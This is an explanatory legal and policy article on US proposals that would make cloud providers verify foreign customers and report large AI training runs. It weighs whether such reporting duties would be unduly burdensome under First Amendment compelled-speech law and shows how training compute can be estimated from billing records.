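# When Reporting Duties on Cloud Computing Providers Become Too Burdensome: Existing Records and New Inspection Systems

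## Cloud providers, AI training and the duty to report

A duty to report AI training requires companies that rent out computing power to tell the government when a customer uses their machines to train a large AI model. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks, and many developers rent those chips over the internet instead of buying them. Since 2021 US officials have drafted rules that would require cloud companies to check who their foreign customers are and, in a later version, report some of what those customers train. The legal question is what a government may require a cloud company to report about such customers, and when the requirement becomes too burdensome. Much depends on whether the company already has the information or would have to look for it.

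### Compute providers and why regulators turn to them

The companies in question are compute providers, which officials call infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defines the service broadly as processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. The customer controls the operating system, stored data and applications, while the provider manages most of the underlying hardware. The definition covers free trials, rented portions of a shared machine and whole servers rented to a single client. Three firms dominate the wider cloud market. Amazon has 29 percent of revenue, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, according to Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science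 and Technology.

The Bureau's draft defines a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. That covers a student's project as well as the largest commercial models, so regulators need a way to identify the large runs. They usually use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. Engineers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify the models to which its "systemic risk" duties apply, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have used one too. The other standard tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which comes from banking. In a KYC check, a business establishes who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

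Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, gives the standard reasons for putting these duties on the provider and not on the developer alone: compute is measurable, its supply is concentrated, and large models depend on it. US export controls added another reason. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese customer can rent the same chips in an American data centre. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of this route that "we also have to think about closing down that avenue" (quoted in Nover, *Enter the cloud wars*). Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched through Chinese procurement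 documents.

The oldest motive for a duty to report is foreign hacking, which has little to do with AI. Hackers abroad rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can serve legal process. Some rent through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from a US provider and sell it on, perhaps without recording who the end customer was.

### One customer account

A hypothetical drug-discovery company in Lisbon rents 1,000 AI chips from a US provider for 30 days. To bill the company and keep the machines running, the provider holds its name, address and payment details, its staff's email addresses, the IP addresses (network addresses) they log in from, the model and number of chips, and the hours of use. All of this is usage data. The chemical data in the training set, the code, the half-trained model and the model's outputs are customer content. The provider stores this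 content but doesn't need to read it to produce an invoice, and the customer may have encrypted it with keys that only the customer holds. Lu notes that Microsoft makes roughly the same distinction, treating subscriber details such as address and payment information as non-content data and whatever customers create and store as content.

Usage data lets a provider calculate the maximum amount of computation in a rental without opening the customer's files. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, a thousand chips running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The provider can then conclude that the rental did not cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but may have crossed one of 10^24. It cannot tell from this calculation whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one to answer queries (inference), or whether the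 model designs medicines or something harmful.

### From two executive orders to one proposed rule

President Trump signed the first US proposal, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US compute providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it did not mention training runs. SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* put the deadline for proposing the rules at 180 days. The order also allowed the Secretary to restrict accounts for foreign people, or whole foreign jurisdictions, with a record of using American cloud services for attacks.

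According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the order required the drafters of the regulation to consider what identifying information providers already had and to avoid placing "an undue burden" on them. This drafting instruction is separate from the constitutional test that uses similar words.

Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it published an advance notice asking how to carry out the order, and it received 21 comments. They reported that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters expected any new requirement to impose some burden.

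Section 4.2(c) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, directed Commerce to propose a second duty. A provider would have to report when a foreign person transacts with it to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have to include at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run. The order extended both duties to foreign resellers, which would have to verify their own customers and send their reports to the US provider. On January 29, 2024, Commerce published a single proposed rule to implement both orders.

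### What providers would have had to collect and report

The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces, has two main halves. Under the identification half, every US provider would keep a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer it would obtain:

- the customer's legal or business name, its address and the locations from which it will use the service
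- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses
- an email address and telephone contact
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access
- the names of the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it

The provider would then check this information, through documents or other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify the programme to Commerce every year. The rule does not cover American customers, but a provider has to ask every customer enough questions to find out who is American. After public feedback, Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers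 because it thought verifying them would be "unduly burdensome" and unnecessary.

Two items on the annual certification form go beyond customer identity. The provider would describe its procedures for identifying when a foreign person transacts with it to train a covered model, and the tools it uses to detect such a training run. A provider that had built no detection tools would have little to report under the second item.

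The reporting duty applies whenever a provider has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The Bureau's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that such a transaction exists or will occur, which officials could infer from a provider's wilful avoidance of the facts. A transaction is covered if it results, or could result, in a foreign person training a model that meets technical conditions Commerce would publish later. Those conditions might include a compute threshold, but they rest on a definition based on the model's capabilities. In one example in the text, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client to specifications that fall outside the rule. The transaction becomes reportable if, after training starts, changes to the procedure or new insights into the model give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

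The provider would have 15 days to file. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would repeat most of the identity details above and add, about the training run:

- the estimated number of computational operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chips
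- the policies for storing and protecting the trained model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs
- any security or insider incident in the previous four years that led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage

The Bureau could ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

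This list is much longer than the one in the Bureau's preamble, which mentions only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. Lu's description of the rule follows the preamble. The difference matters when judging the burden, because the provider's systems already hold the Lisbon company's chip model and rental dates, but the provider would probably have to ask the company for its policies on guarding model weights and its history of break-ins.

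Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification requirements, but not from the training reports, by showing that they followed good security practices against abuse. The maximum civil penalty would be the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violators would face fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce thought the rule might affect as few as 25 firms or, counting every telecommunications reseller in the country, as many as 1,837. It also published an estimate of the compliance costs.

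### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. That day the i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, filed comments and joined a letter from several associations asking Commerce to reconsider. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules before the end of the year, but none came. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's late 2025 tracker entry, *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no step after the close of comments.

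Executive Order 13984 seems to still be in force. A White House notice of March 2026, which extends the underlying national emergency for another year, marks Order 14110 as revoked but not Order 13984. The core of the proposal's customer-identification half therefore still has a presidential order behind it, while the order that called for the training reports is gone. In spring 2026, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The proposal looks dormant, neither final nor formally withdrawn. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an export-control rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on November 19, 2026, but that rule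 uses licences instead of training reports. The 2024 text is still the most detailed US draft of such a duty, and the natural one to test.

### Four kinds of duty

A government that wants to know about the Lisbon company's month of computing could make any of four demands of the provider. The least intrusive is for existing records of the company's name, its payment details, and the chips and hours it used. This is routine disclosure and requires little work from the provider beyond the filing.

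Workload classification comes next. The provider infers from usage data whether the customer was training a model. It does not open the customer's files, but it has to reach a conclusion that its records do not contain.

A duty to judge a model's purpose or capabilities goes further, because a provider cannot tell from chip-hours whether a model would be good at finding software vulnerabilities. The provider would have to question the customer, test the model or look at the content.

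The most intrusive demand is to open encrypted content. The provider cannot decrypt the content if only the customer holds the keys. It faces the same problem if the customer uses confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading it. To comply in either case, the provider would have to build an inspection mechanism, a system for collecting information about the customer's work that it does not otherwise have.

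The 2024 proposal combines these demands. Many of the identity fields cover records that providers already keep, the certification form assumes some classification, and whether a model is covered depends on its capability. The proposal does not require providers to decrypt anything.

Lu argues that US courts would probably uphold a duty to report training runs above a compute threshold, or information the provider already collects for its operations, because the burden on the provider's freedom of speech would be minimal. She argues that the burden could be too great if the provider had to develop new systems to inspect encrypted data, scrutinise training activity or infer what a model can do, especially if it has built its services and promises around knowing little about its customers' data.

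## What "unduly burdensome" means in free-speech law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a law that forces a company to disclose information, even on a Commerce Department form, can infringe it. Lawyers call this compelled speech. If Commerce ordered a provider to report the Lisbon company's 1,000 chips and 30 days, the provider could argue that the government was compelling it to speak, perhaps in breach of its own privacy promises. A court would then have to choose a test for the order, and "unduly burdensome" is part of the most lenient one.

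### From strict scrutiny to the Zauderer test

Lawyers call the main tests levels of scrutiny.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech, by default | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
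| Zauderer test (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws survive when a court applies the Zauderer test. The choice of test therefore largely determines the outcome.

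Both of the easier tests apply to commercial speech. At its core, this is speech that proposes a sale, but courts have extended the category to include facts that help buyers judge a product. The Zauderer test comes from a case about an advertisement in which Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, told potential clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him for leaving out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court sided with the state on this point, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about his services. It also warned that unjustified or unduly burdensome disclosure rules might "chill" protected commercial speech, meaning that advertisers might say less to avoid them.

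Courts have since turned that passage into a list of conditions. One is that the disclosure must be purely factual, a phrase the Supreme Court has never defined. Lu collects definitions from the circuits, the regional federal appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit asks whether facts support the statement and its conclusions. The Ninth Circuit, in a case about radiation warnings for mobile phones, checked whether each sentence was literally true.

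The disclosure also has to be uncontroversial, and courts disagree about how much that excludes. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. Some judges limit that exclusion to heated political disputes, while others extend it to scientific ones. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite decisions that ruled against mandatory cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried food, because scientists disagree about the risk.

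Next, the government must justify the duty by showing that the harm is potentially real, not hypothetical, and that the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial public interest. Lu counts six circuits that accept interests other than protecting consumers from deception. A minority of judges would limit the whole test to misleading advertisements. Even if the disclosure meets all these conditions, the government loses when the duty is unduly burdensome.

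### Lu's argument, premise by premise

Lu applies this test to compute reports. Her view that routine reports would pass and that duties to build inspection systems might fail rests on four premises:

1. Names, IP addresses, payment details and a log of when a training run took place and how much compute it used are factual and uncontroversial.
2. Reporting records that a provider already keeps burdens it very little.
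3. Having to build new inspection mechanisms could burden it too much.
4. A commitment to knowing little about customers' data makes an excessive burden more likely.

Lu expects the government to meet the other conditions easily. National security is a substantial interest, and several administrations have documented foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. A customer could evade the reporting duty by splitting a large job into small ones, or by hiding behind a shell company or stolen credentials, but Lu thinks a court would defer to the government on that problem because the Zauderer test is so lenient. She sees a separate difficulty with a duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious ends, since that judgment may not be purely factual.

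The premise that the records are factual is sound for most of the data, although a log of "training runs" may involve some guesswork because usage data doesn't always distinguish training from other work. The premise that providers already keep these records also seems sound. Lu cites Amazon's technical documentation to show that the company already tracks customers' use of computing and memory because it needs this data to manage its servers.

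The premise about new mechanisms has much less support. Lu cites no decision in which a court treated the cost of building a system as a First Amendment burden. She needs to cite one, or at least explain why a court should treat that cost as a burden.

### Whether engineering cost counts

In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court struck down a disclosure duty as unduly burdensome. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which try to steer women away from abortion, to post notices. Centres without a medical licence had to state that fact in 29 words, on site and in their advertisements, and in as many as 13 languages in some counties. A billboard with the two words "Choose Life" would have had to carry the full notice in every required language, and the Court concluded that the notice would drown out the centre's own message. The Court found the burden excessive without deciding whether the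 Zauderer test applied.

The Ninth Circuit measured burden in much the same way in 2019, when it blocked San Francisco's health warning for sugary drinks. The warning had to fill 20 percent of each advertisement, and evidence suggested that half as much space would be enough. In both cases the burden was the loss of room for the speaker's own message, not the cost of printing. By that measure, a system for inspecting encrypted workloads is hardly a burden, because it doesn't reduce the space available for anyone's advertising.

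Two appeals courts came closer to addressing cost in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, had challenged laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts and required them to disclose what they removed. Both courts applied the Zauderer test to the disclosure duties.

The Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's requirement that a platform send the author of every removed post a "thorough rationale" within seven days. YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021. The court mentioned the cost of setting up such a system, and also stressed that a platform could owe up to $100,000 per claim if its explanations were not thorough enough. That threat might lead a platform to moderate less, and the court regarded moderation as protected speech. It found no likely violation in Florida's more general disclosure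 duties, such as publishing moderation standards.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas duties, which included publishing moderation statistics twice a year, explaining removals to users and running an appeals process. When the platforms complained about the scale of the work, the court said a challenger has to show a burden on its protected speech, not just technical, economic or operational burdens.

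The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because neither court treated expense alone as enough to make a requirement unduly burdensome. The Eleventh Circuit gave weight to cost and liability because they attached to each act of moderation and would discourage it. The Fifth Circuit saw no such link in the Texas law, which required a less demanding explanation than Florida's.

Neither ruling binds a court today. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court vacated both judgments because neither appeals court had properly analysed a facial challenge, which attacks a law across all its applications instead of as it applies to one company. It told the lower courts to determine which services each law covers and then ask, for each service, whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression". That wording favours the Fifth Circuit's reading because it refers to a burden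 on expression. But the Court didn't decide whether compliance costs could be high enough to burden expression indirectly, and it had not agreed to review the general disclosure duties. Judges can still draw on the vacated opinions, and the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) cites both on what counts as commercial speech.

Suppose an inspection system would cost a cloud provider $50 million. Under the Fifth Circuit's reading, that cost alone would not show that the duty is unduly burdensome. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning would help the provider only if the cost made it speak less. A social media platform can avoid having to explain its deletions by deleting less, and deletion is an editorial act. If a cloud provider rents fewer chips to foreigners to avoid inspecting their work, it loses business, but it does not obviously speak less.

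The provider has two better arguments, both about expression. Building the system means writing code, which courts sometimes treat as speech. A provider that truthfully advertises that it cannot read its customers' data would also have to withdraw that claim. In both arguments, the $50 million would serve mainly as evidence of how much the provider had to change. Lu's premise holds in this narrower form. A provider that mainly objects to the expense would do better under administrative law, where a court can ask whether the agency weighed the costs of its rule.

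### Reports that only a regulator reads

Zauderer's advertisement, the pregnancy centres' signs and the soft-drink warnings were all messages to the public, whereas a training report would go to Commerce. There is a reasonable argument that it isn't compelled speech at all.

The leading case is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which an investment manager objected to filing quarterly reports of its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. As the Ninth Circuit recounts, the D.C. Circuit refused to call the reports compelled speech. The D.C. Circuit upheld the duty under something close to rational-basis review, the lenient test courts use for ordinary economic regulation. Its ruling covers only disclosure to the agency, because the dispute over publishing the holdings was not yet ripe.

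An older case resembles the cloud provider's position more closely. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer objected to a tax form on which businesses identify clients who pay in cash and anyone on whose behalf they pay. The Eighth Circuit found no compelled speech because the lawyer only had to hand over information his clients had given him voluntarily, not spread a message he disagreed with. The Lisbon company also voluntarily gave its provider a name, an address and a card number. But if it encrypted its training data with its own keys, it deliberately gave the provider no readable copy, so *Sindel* is much weaker support for the government's position on that data.

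Courts that follow these cases have little need to ask whether a reporting duty is unduly burdensome, because the government needs only a rational reason for requiring the report. The provider's engineering costs are not obviously relevant.

Some decisions hold otherwise, most of them from the Ninth Circuit. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made online businesses report on the risk that their services would harm children. The Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that the First Amendment does not apply to confidential reports to the state. It applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions on a contested subject. It did the same in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), where social media companies had to report whether and how they defined hate speech and misinformation. Freedom of association can also protect information that only officials would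 receive. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) to strike down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors.

*Stolfi* is the most careful attempt to reconcile these lines. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report to a state agency when they raise certain prices sharply, and to explain why. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, called this compelled speech. The Ninth Circuit panel set out two ways to analyse a report to a regulator. PhRMA's approach would apply strict scrutiny to every such report unless it qualifies as commercial speech. Oregon's would apply strict scrutiny only if the report forces the company to make a political or ideological statement. The majority preferred Oregon's approach, partly because PhRMA's would endanger thousands of routine filings, including the annual returns that charities submit to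 the tax authorities. But it didn't have to choose between them, because it held that the price reports were commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny. That holding also allowed it to leave the Zauderer test undecided.

Judge Bea dissented on the duty to explain price rises, which he would have subjected to strict scrutiny, but he accepted the duties to report list prices, time on the market and sales revenue. This lends some support to Lu's premises about routine records, since even a sceptical judge accepted duties to report plain commercial facts.

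PhRMA's view could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny even to confidential reports of chip-hours, which would be an odd result. The *Stolfi* majority called the price reports commercial speech largely because buyers could use them, and Oregon publishes most of what it receives. A confidential filing with Commerce does not inform buyers or advertise anything, so a court might find that it is not commercial speech. The Zauderer test, which Lu assumes governs, is less demanding than strict scrutiny but more demanding than the near-automatic approval in *Full Value Advisors*. Where the lawsuit is filed could matter a good deal, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit, while Commerce has its headquarters in the D.C. Circuit.

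The Supreme Court may settle the point. PhRMA (2026) has asked it to review the Oregon ruling and objects to the use of intermediate instead of strict scrutiny. Oregon (2026) replies that the panel applied settled law and that the appeals courts are not divided. The docket in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, the case's current name, includes a brief from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which has its own dispute over a disclosure law. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's opinion. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, interprets this as a sign that they are considering taking the case and says they make such requests in about a dozen cases a term, out of thousands of petitions.

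### California's training-data and climate laws

xAI's quarrel is with a California statute, AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, among them the sources of the data, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement while the case ran.

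On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant xAI an injunction against California's AI training disclosure law. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes his ruling at length. He held that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. He was also inclined to find them factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. He still declined to use the Zauderer test because, he said, the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than it needs to.

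xAI's defeat is therefore provisional, and the appeal is pending. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026 and that the court had published no decision by November 28. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California on this claim. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

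The ruling weakens Lu's case for expecting courts to apply the lenient test. AB 2013 covers disclosures that developers make about their own products and that their customers can read. If Judge Bernal considered those disclosures too far removed from misleading advertising, a confidential report about someone else's computing is even further removed.

Intermediate scrutiny would also require the government to show that the duty goes no further than necessary, so a provider could point to less demanding alternatives. If Commerce could learn most of what it needs from billing records and a compute threshold, an inspection system would be hard to defend. Evasion would also matter more, because the government must show that its rule will relieve a real harm "to a material degree", and a rule that hackers can avoid by splitting their jobs may not do that. Still, the standard of proof is not severe.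 Oregon cited no data linking price reports to lower drug prices, but the Ninth Circuit accepted as common sense that the reports would help buyers negotiate.

A climate case decided in November 2026 shows a different weakness in compute reports. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged a California law that makes large companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. The Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report their direct emissions and the emissions from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these disclosures as commercial speech because they are factual information about a company's own operations. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and, like the *Stolfi* panel, did not decide whether the Zauderer test was available.

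The majority, however, thought emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties were too loosely connected to the reporting company's own operations and transactions for reports of them to be commercial speech. It held that the duty to report them would probably fail strict scrutiny. It reached the same conclusion about a companion law on climate-related financial risk, which called for subjective judgments. Judge Bennett would have blocked all the emissions reporting. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he reasoned that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The ruling is preliminary, and further review is possible.

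Cloud reports also partly concern third parties. The chips, hours and payments in the Lisbon account describe the provider's own sale. But the 2024 proposal would also have required the provider to report the Lisbon company's policies for protecting model weights and its record of security incidents, which describe the customer's conduct. The training run falls in between, because the customer directs the work but the provider's machines perform it under contract. *Sanchez* therefore supports a line close to Lu's for a reason unrelated to engineering cost, since a provider could object to reporting its customer's security history even if that history were easy to collect.

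### What each side would have to prove

A provider challenging a training-report duty would first have to persuade the court that the report is compelled speech. In the D.C. Circuit, it would have to distinguish *Full Value Advisors*, most plausibly by showing that the duty requires opinions or something more than a filing. Under the Zauderer test, it would then need evidence that the duty burdens expression. An engineering estimate would be enough only if the provider could name the speech it would have to change or give up, such as a specific privacy promise to customers.

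The form of the challenge matters too. After *Moody*, a provider attacking the whole rule would have to address every kind of provider and customer it covers, including the many cases where the data already sits in a billing system. A provider with unusually strict privacy technology would do better to challenge the rule only as it applies to itself. To stop enforcement early, it would have to show that it was likely to win, which xAI could not do on a thin record. Even a successful challenge might remove only part of the rule. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Stolfi* that courts normally strike out the invalid parts of a state law and leave the rest. A court taking a similar approach to a federal rule could remove an inspection duty and keep the duty to report chip-hours.

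How much the government would have to prove to justify the duty would depend on the test. Rational-basis review would require little more than a sensible reason for wanting the information. Under the Zauderer test, *NIFLA* requires the government to prove that the disclosure is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, so Commerce would need evidence that foreign customers' training runs pose a real danger and an explanation of how each item in the report helps it respond. Intermediate scrutiny would also require proof that the reports directly advance that purpose and cover no more than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, Commerce would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which would be especially hard if it could learn nearly as much from existing records.

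## Routine disclosure: what providers already record

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compiled an inventory of what cloud providers already record. They drew on six interviews and the privacy policies of six providers, among them Amazon, Microsoft and smaller companies that rent out AI chips. They want providers to play a larger part in regulating AI, so they had a reason to emphasise what providers can already do. Still, their main finding is hard to dispute, since providers must record how many chips they rent out in order to bill for them.

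### What the records contain

Providers keep records to bill customers, market new services, keep machines running, catch fraud and meet legal duties, though which records they keep varies by provider.

| Record | Main use | Customers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Email address and payment method | Opening the account and charging for it | Almost all |
| Name, billing address, IP addresses, login times, type of device | Billing, security and fraud checks | Most, though the exact set varies by provider |
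| Government identity documents and tax numbers | Legal duties and identity checks | Some |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Billing | All paying customers |
| Data entering and leaving the data centre | Metering and sometimes billing | Most |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Maintenance | Most, once the provider matches machines to accounts |
| How hard the chips and their memory are working | Improving efficiency | Only those of some providers |
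| Code, training data and model settings | None | None; providers design their services not to inspect these |

Of these records, the chip count and hours of use matter most for a compute threshold, and they are also the most reliable. The provider assigns the machines and measures their use, so a customer has almost no way to falsify either figure. A customer can more easily give a false name, pay with someone else's card or disguise its IP address.

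Billing records don't show how hard a customer's chips worked. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or hour, and for reserved machines by the day or month. If the Lisbon company reserved its chips for 30 days, its bill would be the same whether the chips ran constantly or sat idle for a week. To tell the difference, the provider needs utilisation data, which measures how hard the chips worked. Some providers already collect it, and Google and Alibaba have published samples for researchers.

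No major provider publishes exactly how it assigns machines and calculates bills, so outsiders have to infer some of this. According to their privacy policies, providers share some customer records with other companies for fraud prevention and even for marketing. A provider with such a policy would find it awkward to argue that the same records are too sensitive to share with a regulator.

### When a report counts as routine

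Federal law already distinguishes the work a report creates from the work a business would do anyway. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, an agency generally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before it collects information from the public. To get approval, the agency must estimate the burden on the people who will answer. If a form lacks a valid OMB control number, the government cannot penalise a company for ignoring it.

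The Act's regulations, at 5 CFR 1320.3, define burden as the time, effort and money that people spend to produce, keep or provide information for an agency. This includes reading the instructions, searching files, training staff, and buying or building new technology. The regulations exclude work that people would do in the normal course of business, such as keeping records, but only if the agency shows that the work is usual and customary.

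Routine disclosure can be defined in the same terms, as a report drawn from records that the provider keeps as a usual and customary part of its business. In the Lisbon case, the provider would have kept the invoice anyway, so creating and storing it doesn't count as burden. Copying the chip count and dates onto a Commerce form, checking them and certifying their accuracy does count, but this is a small clerical job.

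This definition of burden is much closer to Lu's argument than the First Amendment cases are. It counts engineering costs, which the Fifth Circuit thought irrelevant unless they burdened speech, and, like Lu, it separates existing records from new systems. But it is a rule for estimating costs and sets no maximum. An agency can impose a heavy paperwork burden if it persuades OMB that the information is necessary and useful. The exclusion also does not settle whether the Constitution protects business records from a government demand.

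The agency has to demonstrate that a practice is usual and customary, and the 2024 proposal does not do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it "believes that many" US providers and their foreign resellers already collect the identity data it wanted. It cited no survey, and "many" leaves out an unknown number of providers and resellers. The 2021 comments had described no uniform practice. The Bureau also did not claim the exclusion in the proposal's paperwork estimate.

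Commerce could make a much stronger case for requiring providers to report chip counts and hours, because every provider that charges for computing has to measure what it sells. The case for utilisation data would be weaker, because any provider that does not already monitor its chips would have to start.

### Calculating training compute from a bill

Providers bill for AI chips in chip-hours (one chip for one hour), which, as Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out, convert into a total number of operations. The formula is:

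training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

The bill shows the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation here is the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data and for one another. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation can assume 100 percent, which gives an upper limit on the computation, like the one for the Lisbon rental.

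Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. In that time the chips could perform at most 10,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.9 × 10^14, or about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26, so the provider could conclude from its billing records alone that this customer did not reach it.

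That conclusion depends on the number format. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and some developers train with them. Using them raises the ceiling for the same rental to about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A bill doesn't show which format the customer used, and the 2024 proposal called for reporting the number of operations without distinguishing between formats.

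A slightly larger rental is harder to judge, even at 16-bit precision. In 100 days, 12,000 chips could perform at most about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 4.1 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

| Rental | 16-bit ceiling | 16-bit total at 40% utilisation | 8-bit ceiling | Utilisation needed to reach 10^26 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
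| 10,000 chips, 90 days | 7.7 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 65% |
| 12,000 chips, 100 days | 1.03 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 49% |

The customer with 12,000 chips would have to average 97 percent of peak speed over the 100 days to reach 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, which is far above what large training runs achieve. At 8-bit precision, 49 percent would be enough. A provider therefore can't tell from the bill alone whether this customer crossed the threshold.

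Small differences in the assumptions change the estimate a good deal. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations at 34 percent utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 at the 16-bit speed, and 60,000 would fit a utilisation of about 22 percent. A regulator using a chip count as a trigger would have to settle these assumptions first.

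A provider can measure utilisation with counters on the chips that record how many instructions they carry out, although reading these may require a tool from the manufacturer. It can also estimate utilisation from the flow of data in and out of a chip's memory. If the provider has no software of its own on the rented machine, it can still measure power use and network traffic from outside. Power use is a rough guide, because a chip that draws twice as much electricity isn't necessarily doing twice as much arithmetic. The provider would therefore have to calibrate its estimates for each type of chip.

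A duty to report actual compute goes beyond routine disclosure for a provider that doesn't already measure it. The extra step is modest, because the tools exist and the provider doesn't need to read the customer's files. Heim and colleagues add that the provider should explain in its terms of service how it collects and uses this data. The measured total is only an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have used the chips for several jobs. To separate the jobs, the provider would have to infer what type of work each one was.

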